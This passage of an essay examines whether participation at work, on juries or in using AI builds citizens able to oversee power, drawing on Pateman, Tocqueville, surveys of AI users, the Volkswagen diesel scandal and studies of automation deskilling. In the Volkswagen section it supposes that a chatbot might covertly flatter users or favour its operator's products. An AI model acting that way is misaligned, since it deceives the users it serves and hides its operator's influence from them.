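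Every morning the supervisor of each sewing group gave a 20-minute talk and wrote a production target for each worker on a whiteboard. Once a week for six weeks, randomly chosen groups instead had a meeting where the supervisor kept quiet while a research assistant encouraged workers to discuss problems, and each worker then announced her own target. In the other groups, an assistant silently watched the usual talk. The second experiment, with 172 administrative staff in 32 departments of an American university, used much the same format, except that trained supervisors led the discussions.

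The researchers surveyed the Chinese workers four weeks after the last meeting and the American staff two weeks after. These are the average scores:

| Measure | Participatory meetings | Usual meetings |
|---|---|---|
| China: deference to authority (scale of 1–6) | 3.87 | 4.23 |
| China: belief that the world is just (1–6) | 3.86 | 4.10 |
| China: interest in taking part in politics (1–6) | 4.06 | 3.80 |
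| China: taking part in family and social life (1–6) | 4.54 | 4.41 |
| US: deference to authority (1–7) | 2.70 | 2.90 |
| US: belief that the world is just (1–7) | 3.93 | 4.18 |

The shifts are small, at most about a third of a point on the answer scales, and the American results barely reach the usual standard of statistical significance. Still, meetings totaling two hours changed attitudes that psychologists had treated as nearly fixed. Because attendance was randomly assigned, the differences can't be explained by people who like meetings choosing to attend.

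The experiments provide less evidence about competence. The meetings gave workers no new information about their jobs, and the Chinese workers decided only their own targets, so in Pateman's terms this was barely participation. Fuller participation might do much more, or people may change because they are listened to, whether or not they gain any power.

Wu and Paluck also found that the Chinese workers became more critical of authority in general but came to think better of their own factory's management. This should worry anyone who hopes to restrain operators through participation, because a company that held listening sessions about its AI system might make people more sceptical of other authorities but not of the company itself.

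Studies of confidence, usually measured as political efficacy (a person's sense of being able to understand and influence politics), have mixed results. *High Involvement Work Systems and Political Efficacy* followed a workplace that gave its staff more say. Efficacy didn't change overall, but it rose in a department where the scheme had strong support and worked well, and fell in another where labour relations were bad and managers gave the scheme little backing. Carter (2006), in *Political participation and the workplace*, also found no strong evidence of a link between participation at work and efficacy, and thought the process must be more complicated than Pateman supposed. If so, people may learn from a failed scheme that speaking up is useless, which would leave them worse off than if there had been no scheme.

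### From the workplace to politics

Pateman's second premise, which Vieta, Cheney, Noyes and others call the "spillover thesis", has attracted more research. Much of it relies on single surveys that cover both people's jobs and their politics. In a 2018 article, for example, John Budd, Ryan Lamare and Andrew Timming used survey data from 27 European countries and found that people with more say at work were also more active in politics.

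Such findings can't show that the job caused the activism, because people are not assigned to committees at random. Suppose a workplace has 1,000 workers, of whom 300 are outgoing. Of the outgoing workers, 80% vote and 60% join the works committee. Of the other 700, 50% vote and 10% join. If sitting on the committee has no effect on voting, 179 of its 250 members will vote (72%), as will 411 of the 750 other workers (55%). Researchers who surveyed the workplace might credit the committee with a gap of 17 points that selection alone produced.

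Researchers can adjust for education, age and income, but seldom for everything that makes one person more outgoing than another. A panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, does better because it can show whether they become more politically active after their work changes. Per Adman's 2008 study *Does workplace experience enhance political participation?* used a panel representative of the Swedish population and found no effect. Adman argued that earlier studies had probably overestimated the effect because they relied on single surveys.

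This result is serious evidence against the carry-over premise, but it mostly concerns ordinary jobs. Few Swedes had worked in a worker-run firm, so the panel could provide little evidence about the effects of working in one. A literature review, *Spillover effect of workplace democracy* (2022), describes the evidence as inconsistent.

Wu and Paluck's Chinese experiment avoids the selection problem but measures political activity poorly. The workers reported their own activity, and one of the questions was how often they followed political news. The researchers didn't ask the American staff about activity outside work. Nobody checked whether anyone in either country went to a meeting, signed a petition or voted.

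Juries allow a better test of behaviour, because courts summon people more or less at random and governments keep records of who votes. John Gastil, an American scholar of political communication, and colleagues matched court records to voting histories for more than 13,000 jurors in seven US states. They compared jurors who had deliberated with people whose service ended before deliberation, often for reasons outside their control, such as a late guilty plea. People who had seldom voted before were a few percentage points more likely to vote after deliberating in a criminal trial, while regular voters had little room to improve.

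Civil juries, which Tocqueville thought taught citizens more, showed no such effect overall. Valerie Hans, Gastil and Traci Feller looked more closely in 2014 and found the effect for some civil juries, including those that had twelve members or had to reach a unanimous verdict. A possible explanation is that these jurors had to argue with one another for longer, which also fits Tocqueville's remark that civil jurors rely on the judge.

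The jury research is the best evidence that practice in one public setting carries over to another. But it doesn't support Pateman's emphasis on work, because a jury differs from a works committee in many ways. A jury has full power over the question before it, and its members know that a stranger's liberty may depend on them.

### Whether rulers find such a public harder to ignore

Hardly anyone has tested Pateman's third premise directly. A small rise in turnout among people who didn't vote before doesn't show that officials behave differently. The premise is plausible where skilled citizens can turn to a rival candidate, a free newspaper or an independent court. If tenants can read a contract, someone is more likely to trace a favour to the mayor, and if they can organise, the mayor is likely to lose more votes over it. Without any of these institutions, the same tenants may know exactly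 what went wrong and still be unable to do anything about it. Two attempts to bring ordinary workers into administration under a single ruling party show how much these institutions matter.

Vladimir Lenin argued in *The State and Revolution*, written a few weeks before he took power in 1917, that ordinary people could soon run the state. He thought capitalism had already reduced much of the work of government to "accounting and control", meaning supervision, record-keeping, simple arithmetic and writing receipts, which anyone who could read could do. If everybody took a turn at this work, for an ordinary worker's wage and subject to recall, there would be no separate class of officials to capture the state. Someone could make the same argument about AI today, since a chatbot may let any tenant check a budget, a task that once required an accountant.

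As Lenin had promised, the new government decreed in November 1917 that workers' elected committees had the right to inspect their firms' books and supervise production. Within months it had placed these committees under the trade unions and a central economic council. In the spring of 1918, with industry collapsing, Lenin called for workers to obey a single manager during working hours and for high salaries to attract experts from the old middle class. By the end of 1920, single managers ran most nationalised factories.

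Lenin admitted much of this. In 1919 he told a party congress that the soviets, the elected councils on which the state supposedly rested, were government for the working people by their most advanced section, not yet government by the working people. He blamed the working people's low level of education. In 1920 the government set up a Workers' and Peasants' Inspectorate to have ordinary workers check on officials. By 1923 Lenin thought it had no authority.

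Civil war, hunger and widespread illiteracy would have strained any system, so the Russian case is not a clean test of mass participation. But Lenin's argument had a flaw that peace wouldn't have fixed. Simple records make it easier to see what an organisation is doing, but they don't make it simple to judge whether a factory should make ploughs or rifles. By the early 1920s the Communist Party had also suppressed its rivals and banned organised factions among its own members, so workers who found something wrong in the books could report it only to people they had no power to remove.

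Yugoslavia gave workers more formal power, and for much longer. A 1950 law placed state firms under workers' councils elected by the whole workforce. Over the next two decades, the councils gained the right to approve plans, divide up the firm's income and take part in choosing its director. The ruling party, renamed the League of Communists in 1952, remained the only legal party. In 1958, coal miners at Trbovlje in Slovenia went on strike against the firm they formally managed.

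Directors and their technical staff made most business decisions, within limits set by the party and local government. In the late 1960s, the Yugoslav sociologist Josip Obradović studied who spoke at workers' council meetings in twenty firms and found that senior managers and party members did most of the talking. Pateman, who devoted a chapter to Yugoslavia, thought the party's role was important but did not cancel out self-management. She also thought the 1965 economic reforms were important because they had helped increase experts' influence, including within the councils. Many people had served on the councils by then, but the ordinary worker was fairly apathetic.

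Pateman drew only tentative conclusions from Yugoslavia. She suspected that workers had too little say over their daily jobs on the shop floor, and thought it premature to declare industrial democracy unworkable in the West. Her caution is fair, but Yugoslavia still counts against a simple version of her first premise, because a seat on a council doesn't make people competent or confident if someone else understands the accounts. The case also bears on her third premise, because even an excellent council member had no lawful way to use their skills in a rival party.

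AI could make this imbalance worse. If a firm's managers rely on a system that only its supplier understands, an elected council may get no useful answers when it questions the managers.

### Who turns up

Bagg's objection to participatory reform concerns democracies with free elections. In *Samuel Bagg on Resisting State Capture*, an episode of the podcast Democracy in Question?, he argues that people with time and resources dominate local school boards, zoning commissions and environmental hearings because they have the means to inform themselves, organise and attend. As a result, he says, polluting factories end up in poor minority neighbourhoods, where residents didn't organise in time, and never in rich white ones.

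Choosing participants by lottery, as citizens' assemblies do, deals with part of this problem. But Bagg points out that elites can still set the agenda, pick the experts, decide what information participants receive and ignore the result. President Emmanuel Macron set up France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate after the yellow-vest protests. Its 150 members, drawn by lot, made proposals that Bagg thinks were more radical than Macron had expected, and Macron then backed away from many of them. Bagg recommends being suspicious at first of any reform that includes more people, since such reforms tend to make progress when they suit those already in power.

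Bagg told the podcast that ordinary people need to be more active and that the question is which forms of activity serve their interests. His disagreement with participatory democrats is therefore partly about how to design participation.

A participatory democrat can reply that people attend the meetings in Bagg's examples unpaid and in their spare time. Tocqueville's townships, by contrast, paid their officers and fined people who refused to serve, and in the Chinese factory, Wu and Paluck used a morning meeting that workers already had to attend. On this view, France's climate convention failed because it had no power, so the remedy would be to give such bodies the right to decide. Pateman would add that her theory explains unequal attendance, since people whose jobs have taught them to keep quiet are unlikely to speak up at a zoning hearing.

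The reply also counts against Bagg's own programme. He relies on tenants' unions and similar organisations to oppose elites, and their members need civic skills, which people often learn at work.

But paying people to attend solves only part of the problem. Yugoslav workers didn't need spare time to take part in their council, yet managers still dominated the discussion because they knew the business. A housing board with ten paid tenants could end up in the same position if the contractor wrote every briefing. To do much against capture, the tenants would need advisers the contractor did not choose and the power to refuse the ranking.

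### Tocqueville and AI

Several recent writers have seen AI as the tutelary power that Tocqueville feared. The fullest version is *Greatness and the Machine*, a 2026 lecture from the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds AI developers. The lecturer explains that Tocqueville feared both a state that manages people's affairs and a majority opinion so strong that people stop thinking for themselves. These were separate in his day, but an AI assistant can combine them because it does things for people and also shapes what they think, in private and one person at a time.

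The lecturer imagines a journalist called Elena who starts by asking an assistant for summaries and gradually lets it choose her angles too. She writes faster than ever and feels independent, but her rivals ask the same system and get the same consensus view. In the lecturer's terms, she still has agency, the ability to get things done, but has lost autonomy, which means framing a question and owning the judgement. The worry for democratic control is that a story about an operator might go unwritten because no assistant suggested it. Elena is hypothetical, so experiments would have to test whether real users lose abilities in this way.

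The lecture's remedy is more doubtful. The lecturer sets aside questions about who owns the models and how to regulate them, saying that these belong to Montesquieu, the theorist of divided powers, and that Tocqueville offered no policy programme. Instead, the lecturer wants developers to build tools that leave their users more capable. But Tocqueville did propose institutions. In the chapter after his warning about the tutelary power, he recommends giving some administrative powers to bodies of private citizens, electing more officials, and protecting associations, a free press and strong courts. He also defends legal formalities because they slow the powerful down and give the weak time to look around. Better tools would be welcome, but a plan that relies on developers choosing to build them leaves the public dependent on the developers' goodwill.

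Operators also have a commercial reason not to require effort from users. A reader commenting on the lecture asked whether the large AI companies would ever deliberately build that in, when convenience makes their products grow.

One objection to all such comparisons is that Tocqueville was worried about the state, while most of the AI that people use comes from companies. But *Tocqueville on Servants, Servitude, and Impersonal Domination* (Halikias, 2025) argues that he saw the same mild domination in markets and public opinion, which suggests that his warning covers companies too. On this account, people who dislike open hierarchy accept control more readily when it has no visible master and everyone involved speaks of a contract between equals. Although the paper is not about AI, this description fits AI subscriptions fairly well.

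Another objection is that Tocqueville knew too little about technology to be a guide to it. An essay in The New Atlantis replies that he wrote about it at length in his work on industrial England, and that he saw how the same machines could make people more comfortable, more dependent and less secure.

Writing as A. E. Snow, a winner of Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay contest thinks the comparison with Tocqueville doesn't go far enough. Snow points out that a tutelary state still needs its people to work, vote, administer and fight, so it has a reason to keep them capable. If AI can do most of those things, people become superfluous rather than childlike. Snow hopes they would then turn to groups that can't exist without members, such as chess clubs, craft traditions and parishes, and that the state would protect these groups without running them. Such groups might well preserve the habit of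 acting together that Tocqueville admired, but they would not replace the township, whose members could also vote to tax themselves, build a school and choose who ran it.

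## What routine use of AI teaches people about those who run it

Tocqueville's townspeople learned about government by running a small piece of it. People who use AI run nothing, because an operator decides how the system behaves. The hope that they will learn enough to control operators anyway depends on four claims:

- People who use AI come to understand how it works and where it fails.
- They also learn about the operators, including what those companies and agencies want and who could make them change.
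- People who understand these things want somebody to oversee the operators.
- Their demand for oversight reaches the people who make policy.

### What users learn about the tool

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the first claim in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, using a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults. (Three of the authors work for Google and two for the research arm of the Ad Council, which makes public-service advertising.) Overall, 70% of respondents said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. People who used it were about as aware of this as people who didn't, even though anyone who uses a chatbot for long will probably catch it in a mistake. After the researchers adjusted for people's feelings about AI and how well they said they knew it, using it made no detectable difference to whether someone expected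 frequent mistakes.

Self-rated familiarity with AI did make a difference. People who called themselves very familiar with it had 2.64 times the odds of expecting frequent mistakes as people who said they weren't familiar with it at all. (Odds differ from probability. If 20% of the least familiar group expected frequent mistakes, this ratio would put the very familiar group at about 40%.) A defender of the first claim could argue that using AI makes people feel familiar with it, so adjusting for familiarity may hide part of the effect of use. But respondents rated their own familiarity, and nobody tested what they knew.

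Respondents' comments suggest that people draw opposite lessons from using AI. Some had received references to works that didn't exist, and now checked everything. Others had checked at first, found few errors and stopped. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked AI's output at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never did. About one in nine said they checked when something looked wrong, which protects them only against errors they can recognise. For example, if a chatbot gives a tenant a believable but wrong deadline for an appeal, the tenant finds out that chatbots make such errors only when the appeal fails.

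Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. Because that figure includes adults who don't use AI, the share among users must be higher.

More use has not made Americans feel better informed either. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports that the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI went from 47% to 45%. People may have been judging themselves by a higher standard, since AI systems changed a great deal that year. Still, if using AI reliably improved people's understanding of it, at least some of them would probably notice.

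### From the tool to its operator

A chatbot's user sees its answers but not what the company trained it to avoid, what the company does with the conversation, or what the company has agreed to do for a government. Using a chatbot also reveals nothing about other operators' systems, such as one that ranks people on a housing waiting list.

Quinnipiac asked Americans whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent their interests. In March 2026, 5% said yes, the same as a year before. The share who said no rose from 37% to 47%, while the share who said they didn't know enough to answer fell from 54% to 46%. The share who trust AI's output most or almost all of the time hardly moved, from 22% to 21%.

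This gives some support to the second claim, because people became more ready to judge operators during a year in which they used AI more. But they also saw news about AI companies throughout that year, and Quinnipiac University's trend figures don't separate users from non-users. Nearly half the public still felt unable to say whose interests the developers serve.

Data on confidence in companies give less support to the idea that routine use of AI teaches people about those who run it. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 49% of American adults say they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. In both years, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

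Although the total held steady, the two parties moved in opposite directions. Lack of confidence in companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Pew found a larger change in lack of confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, which fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Between the surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Differences in use do not explain the split well, because supporters of the two parties use AI about equally often, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Many people seem to judge the regulators of AI by what they think of the government in general.

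Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares surveys from more than 30 countries and finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

### Knowledge and the demand for rules

The best evidence for the third claim comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The main part was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers show people pairs of invented options with randomly varied features and infer from their choices how much each feature matters.

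Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to protect people from harm or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would draw them up, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 points. The other two features mattered much less, with government rules and international rules each gaining about three points. The preference for safety was weaker in India, and in China it was too small to rule out chance. Brazilians slightly preferred rules drawn up by technology firms.

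Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked everyone whether AI requires regulation. The average answer was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. People who later answered three factual questions about AI correctly scored 0.26 points higher than the rest, after adjustment for age, education, income and attitudes to AI, among other things. This supports the third claim, though the difference is small. People with high education scored 0.66 points higher than those with low education, and people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Knowledgeable people also favoured government rules over company rules more than others did, but they preferred safety over innovation about as much as everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned the comparisons by knowledge, so they treat them as exploratory.

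The study measures knowledge of AI, not use of it. To pass its short test, people had to recognise face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as something people fear from AI. Only about 23% passed. People could learn all three facts from a newspaper without ever using a chatbot, and a daily user could easily miss one. The results therefore leave the first claim untested and can't show that using AI leads people to support regulation.

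People who say they know more about AI tend to be both more concerned and more enthusiastic about it. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, against 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But the first group was also more excited about AI (44% against 12%) and more likely to trust its output most or almost all of the time (25% against 12%).

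### Heavy users and people who stay away

Annenberg's survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026 grouped people by how often they had used AI in the past month: not at all, up to a few times (light users), or many times or almost every day (heavy users).

| View (% of each group) | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over ten years | 9 | 14 | 29 |
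| AI will be bad for the US over ten years | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| AI will be good for education and skills | 14 | 23 | 44 |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71 | 70 | 63 |
| Government has done about the right amount | 15 | 21 | 29 |
| Government has done too much | 13 | 8 | 6 |

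Heavy users are about three times as likely as non-users to expect AI to be good for the country. The gap is also wide on education, where many heavy users may have found AI useful themselves. It disappears on privacy and jobs, where the outcome depends more on what companies and employers decide, and heavy users trust those decisions no more than non-users do.

Heavy users of AI are a little more content than non-users with what the government has done to regulate it, but most still think it has done too little. They are also the least likely to say it has done too much. The eight-point gap between non-users and heavy users could be due to chance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey found a similar gap, though most of the same people responded to both surveys. The difference between parties is much larger, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying the government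 has done too little.

In October, the progressive polling project Navigator Research found that 40% of frequent users are more hopeful than anxious about AI, compared with 11% of people who use it rarely or never (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Yet 62% of frequent users want more regulation, close to the 66% among all adults, and so do 57% of people who say they love the technology.

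Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of Americans want strict regulation of AI and 25% want minimal regulation to promote innovation. About three-quarters want employers, companies and schools to tell people when they use AI to evaluate them or make decisions about them. People who use AI daily also worry about it.

Using AI predicts approval of the technology quite strongly, but it predicts lower demand for rules only weakly. Non-users want rules at least as much as users do, which counts against the expectation that use makes the public more watchful of operators. But the weak link between use and lower demand for rules also counts against the idea that operators can win the public over to light regulation by giving everyone a good chatbot.

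### Why these gaps don't show that use changes minds

As with the works committees, selection could explain much of the gap, because people who already like AI may use it more. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 54% of people who don't use chatbots gave concern about their personal information as a major reason, and 45% gave distrust of the chatbots' accuracy. These opinions seem to have influenced their decision not to use chatbots.

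Patterns across groups can also be the opposite of patterns across individuals. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 are the most pessimistic age group, with 48% expecting AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Young people may have more to fear from AI at work, whatever they think of it as a tool. Someone who looked only at age might conclude that using AI makes people pessimistic, the opposite of what they might conclude from Annenberg's table alone.

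Who counts as a heavy user also changes, so the group's views can shift without anyone changing their mind. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, the share of heavy users who expected AI to be good for the country rose from 23% to 29%, while the share among all adults rose only from 17% to 18%. Over the same period, heavy users fell from 38% to 34% of adults, and non-users rose from 16% to 21%. The increase in optimism among heavy users could have come from less enthusiastic ones cutting back, or from chance.

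The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, which would allow a panel comparison like the Swedish one on work and politics. But its report gives only the average change in answers, without separating people whose AI use rose from the rest. Comparing those groups would still leave some doubt, because people who come to view AI more favorably for another reason may then start using it more.

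In those surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in four months. It rose by 11 points among non-users of AI and by 12 among both light and heavy users, so using AI seems to have had nothing to do with this shift in opinion about operators' plans. Whatever changed people's minds affected all three groups about equally, as news coverage or a local planning dispute would.

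Swiss residents became less accepting of AI making decisions as it became more familiar. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 of them in early 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and a similar number in summer 2023. They asked about AI making seven kinds of decision, including whether to grant a loan, interview a job applicant or release a prisoner. On average across the seven, the share who found AI's role "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%.

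The Swiss results fit the idea that people who use AI themselves want more human control over it, since 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT by the second survey. They also fit several other explanations, because the share of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI had grown sharply too and the two surveys questioned different people. Baumann and colleagues so describe an association with the AI boom and don't claim that using ChatGPT caused the change. Americans have also grown more worried over a longer period. Pew Research Center found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021.

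A convincing test would give a random half of a group of non-users an AI subscription and a reason to use it, then compare what the two halves knew and wanted a year later. Wu and Paluck did something similar when they randomly assigned factory workers to meetings. Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment, but they randomly varied the proposals, so their study shows how people respond to different kinds of regulation and can't show how knowledge or use of AI affects people.

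### From wanting rules to voting for them

People can tell a pollster that AI needs more regulation without caring much about it. The fourth claim holds only if they care enough to reward or punish politicians over it, and in December 2025 few did. When Navigator asked Americans to choose the five issues that mattered most for the president and Congress, only 7% included AI. By October 2026, 21% did, about the same share as for crime or taxes. But 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, so a politician who helped an AI company could still hope that voters would focus on other issues.

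People also disagree about who should regulate AI. When Navigator asked them to choose up to three bodies they would trust to do it, 48% chose independent experts outside government and industry, 33% chose a new federal agency, 21% chose AI companies, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. In February, Pew Research Center found that only 5% of Americans had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Many people therefore want more regulation from a government they think regulates badly. That could lead them to press for a better regulator or to give up on regulation.

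### The Volkswagen diesels

Cars are a good test of how much familiarity can teach people, because owners spend years with them and pay far more for them than for a chatbot. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test but cut them back on the road, where some models emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American law allowed.

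Millions of people drove these cars for years without noticing the cheating. They couldn't measure the gas, and the cars drove well, so their experience gave them no reason to complain. The cheating even suited them in some ways, because full pollution controls could have meant worse fuel economy or more frequent refills of the cleaning fluid some models used, while the harm fell on everyone who breathed the air.

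Outside testers discovered the problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on American roads. It expected the cars to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The engineers fitted portable equipment to three cars. Two, both Volkswagens, had passed in the laboratory but emitted many times the legal limit on the road.

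The group published the results in 2014. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then spent more than a year asking Volkswagen to explain them. The company blamed technical problems and offered a recall that didn't solve them. It admitted using the software in September 2015, after the regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next diesel models.

Owners became important only after this. They had paid for "clean diesel" and now had cars that were worth much less, so they had a grievance and a legal claim. In 2016, Volkswagen agreed to an American settlement of up to $14.7 billion, including about $10 billion to buy back or repair some 475,000 cars and compensate their owners. The large number of owners made the penalty much larger, but it had not helped people notice the cheating.

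The consequences for Volkswagen also depended on the law. The European Union had about 8.5 million of the affected cars, many times more than the United States, yet for years most European owners got little more than a software update. Germany didn't introduce a suitable form of group lawsuit until 2018. Two years later, Volkswagen agreed to pay about €830 million to roughly a quarter of a million German owners, while many others sued on their own. The company faced harsher consequences in the United States, despite having fewer affected owners there, because they could sue together and regulators could keep new models off the market.

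Some AI systems resemble the diesels. A chatbot might flatter its users or favour its operator's products in ways that no single conversation reveals, and outsiders could detect this by asking it the same questions thousands of times. But AI users would find it harder to get redress than the car owners did, because someone who uses a free chatbot has nothing to sell back and may have suffered no loss that a court could value in money.

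The housing list is even harder to judge. The households on it are not the contractor's customers, and most of them have never used its system, even if they often use a chatbot. The West Virginia engineers could test a Volkswagen on a public road without asking the company, and they could compare its emissions with a legal limit. Nobody could test the housing ranking that way without records that the city or the contractor holds.

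## What automation does to unassisted ability

Using AI seems to teach people little about the operators behind it. It may also make them worse at reading, checking and reasoning on their own. Most research on this concerns doctors, students, programmers and pilots, whose work is easier to score than a citizen's.

### Losing a skill and losing a tool

Suppose a housing officer checks applications for mistakes. She finds 70 of every 100 mistakes on her own and 90 with an AI checker. After she has used the checker for a year, it breaks down for a day, and she finds only 60.

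Losing the tool accounts for 20 points of that 30-point drop. She would have lost the same 20 points if the checker had broken down in its first week, before it could have affected her own ability. Only the other 10 points suggest that she has changed. The change could be deskilling, the loss of an ability because a machine now does the task. It could also be reduced effort, if she has got used to the checker catching whatever she misses. A bonus for every mistake found might restore her effort within the hour, whereas a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

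Her new colleague, who has never worked without the checker, finds 45. He failed to acquire skill rather than losing it, because the checker did the work while he should have been learning how.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes separately measuring how much performance drops when a tool is removed and how past use of the tool affects later ability. A large drop is not evidence of harm, because removing any useful tool lowers performance. The effect on later ability depends on what the AI replaced. People who practise with AI may end up better than people who don't practise at all, but worse than those who practise unaided.

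*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to define deskilling as making worse decisions without the tool than one would have made had one never used it. If the officer would have improved to 75 over the year without the checker, her loss is 15 points, but a study that compared her only with her past self would find a loss of 10.

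### Planners, monitors and pilots

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, made deskilling a central idea in the study of work with *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution. They collect skilled workers' knowledge, move it to a planning office, and send it back as instructions that lower-paid workers can follow. One of his examples was the machine tool controlled by coded tape. Machinists used to read the drawing and decide how to cut the metal, but with the new tools a programmer made those decisions and a less skilled operator tended the machine. Braverman thought the technology didn't require this split, since machinists could have learned to write the programs, but that managers preferred it because it lowered wages and gave them control over the pace of work.

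Critics replied that Braverman underestimated workers' resistance and the new skilled jobs that automation creates. His claim is also more about the skills jobs require than the skills workers have, and a machinist whose job has been simplified might keep his old skills for years.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave those operators whatever tasks the designers couldn't automate. Usually that means watching the system and taking over when it fails. But people seldom stay alert for long when almost nothing happens. They also lose skills they don't use, and they need those skills most during a failure, when something unusual is going on and there may be little time. Bainbridge noticed that the first people to supervise automated plants had run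 them by hand, so the plants relied on skills that later staff wouldn't have. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they rarely did so at work. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a generally sceptical review, still treats aviation as the best-established case of automation wearing down skill. But Casner and colleagues had no matching group of pilots who had flown without automation, so their results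 can't show how much of the trouble automation caused.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their employer took the system away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Doctors who look for polyps

The best-known evidence that AI deskills experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

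Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review of the study for other specialists, describes its weaknesses. The study was observational, and the earlier and later patients differed. Women made up 62% of the earlier patients and 55% of the later ones, and more patients had sedation in the later period. It isn't clear that chance alone decided which of the later patients went without AI. The researchers also didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical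 reasoning, adds that seasonal changes could have affected the results.

The smaller share of women in the later group probably doesn't explain the fall in the detection rate. Men in the study were much more likely to have an adenoma found, so having more men should have raised the rate. Patients in the two groups may still have differed in ways the researchers didn't record.

Margondai and colleagues also argue that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with the other results, since neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly. That argument seems too strong. The average fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. This was similar to the drop in the main measure and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Detection of advanced adenomas didn't change, but doctors found so few that a moderate decline would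 be hard to see.

Even if AI caused the Polish decline, it may have reduced the doctors' effort rather than their ability to recognise an adenoma. The researchers suggested, as quoted in Scientific American, that regular exposure to AI can leave doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. Another team had earlier found that doctors' eyes travel less far across the screen when the AI is on, a habit they could carry into examinations without it.

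A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 helps distinguish habit from lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

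| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, and the less experienced group's apparent gain almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Six of the 13 doctors found less at the end than at the beginning, five found more, and two stayed about the same.

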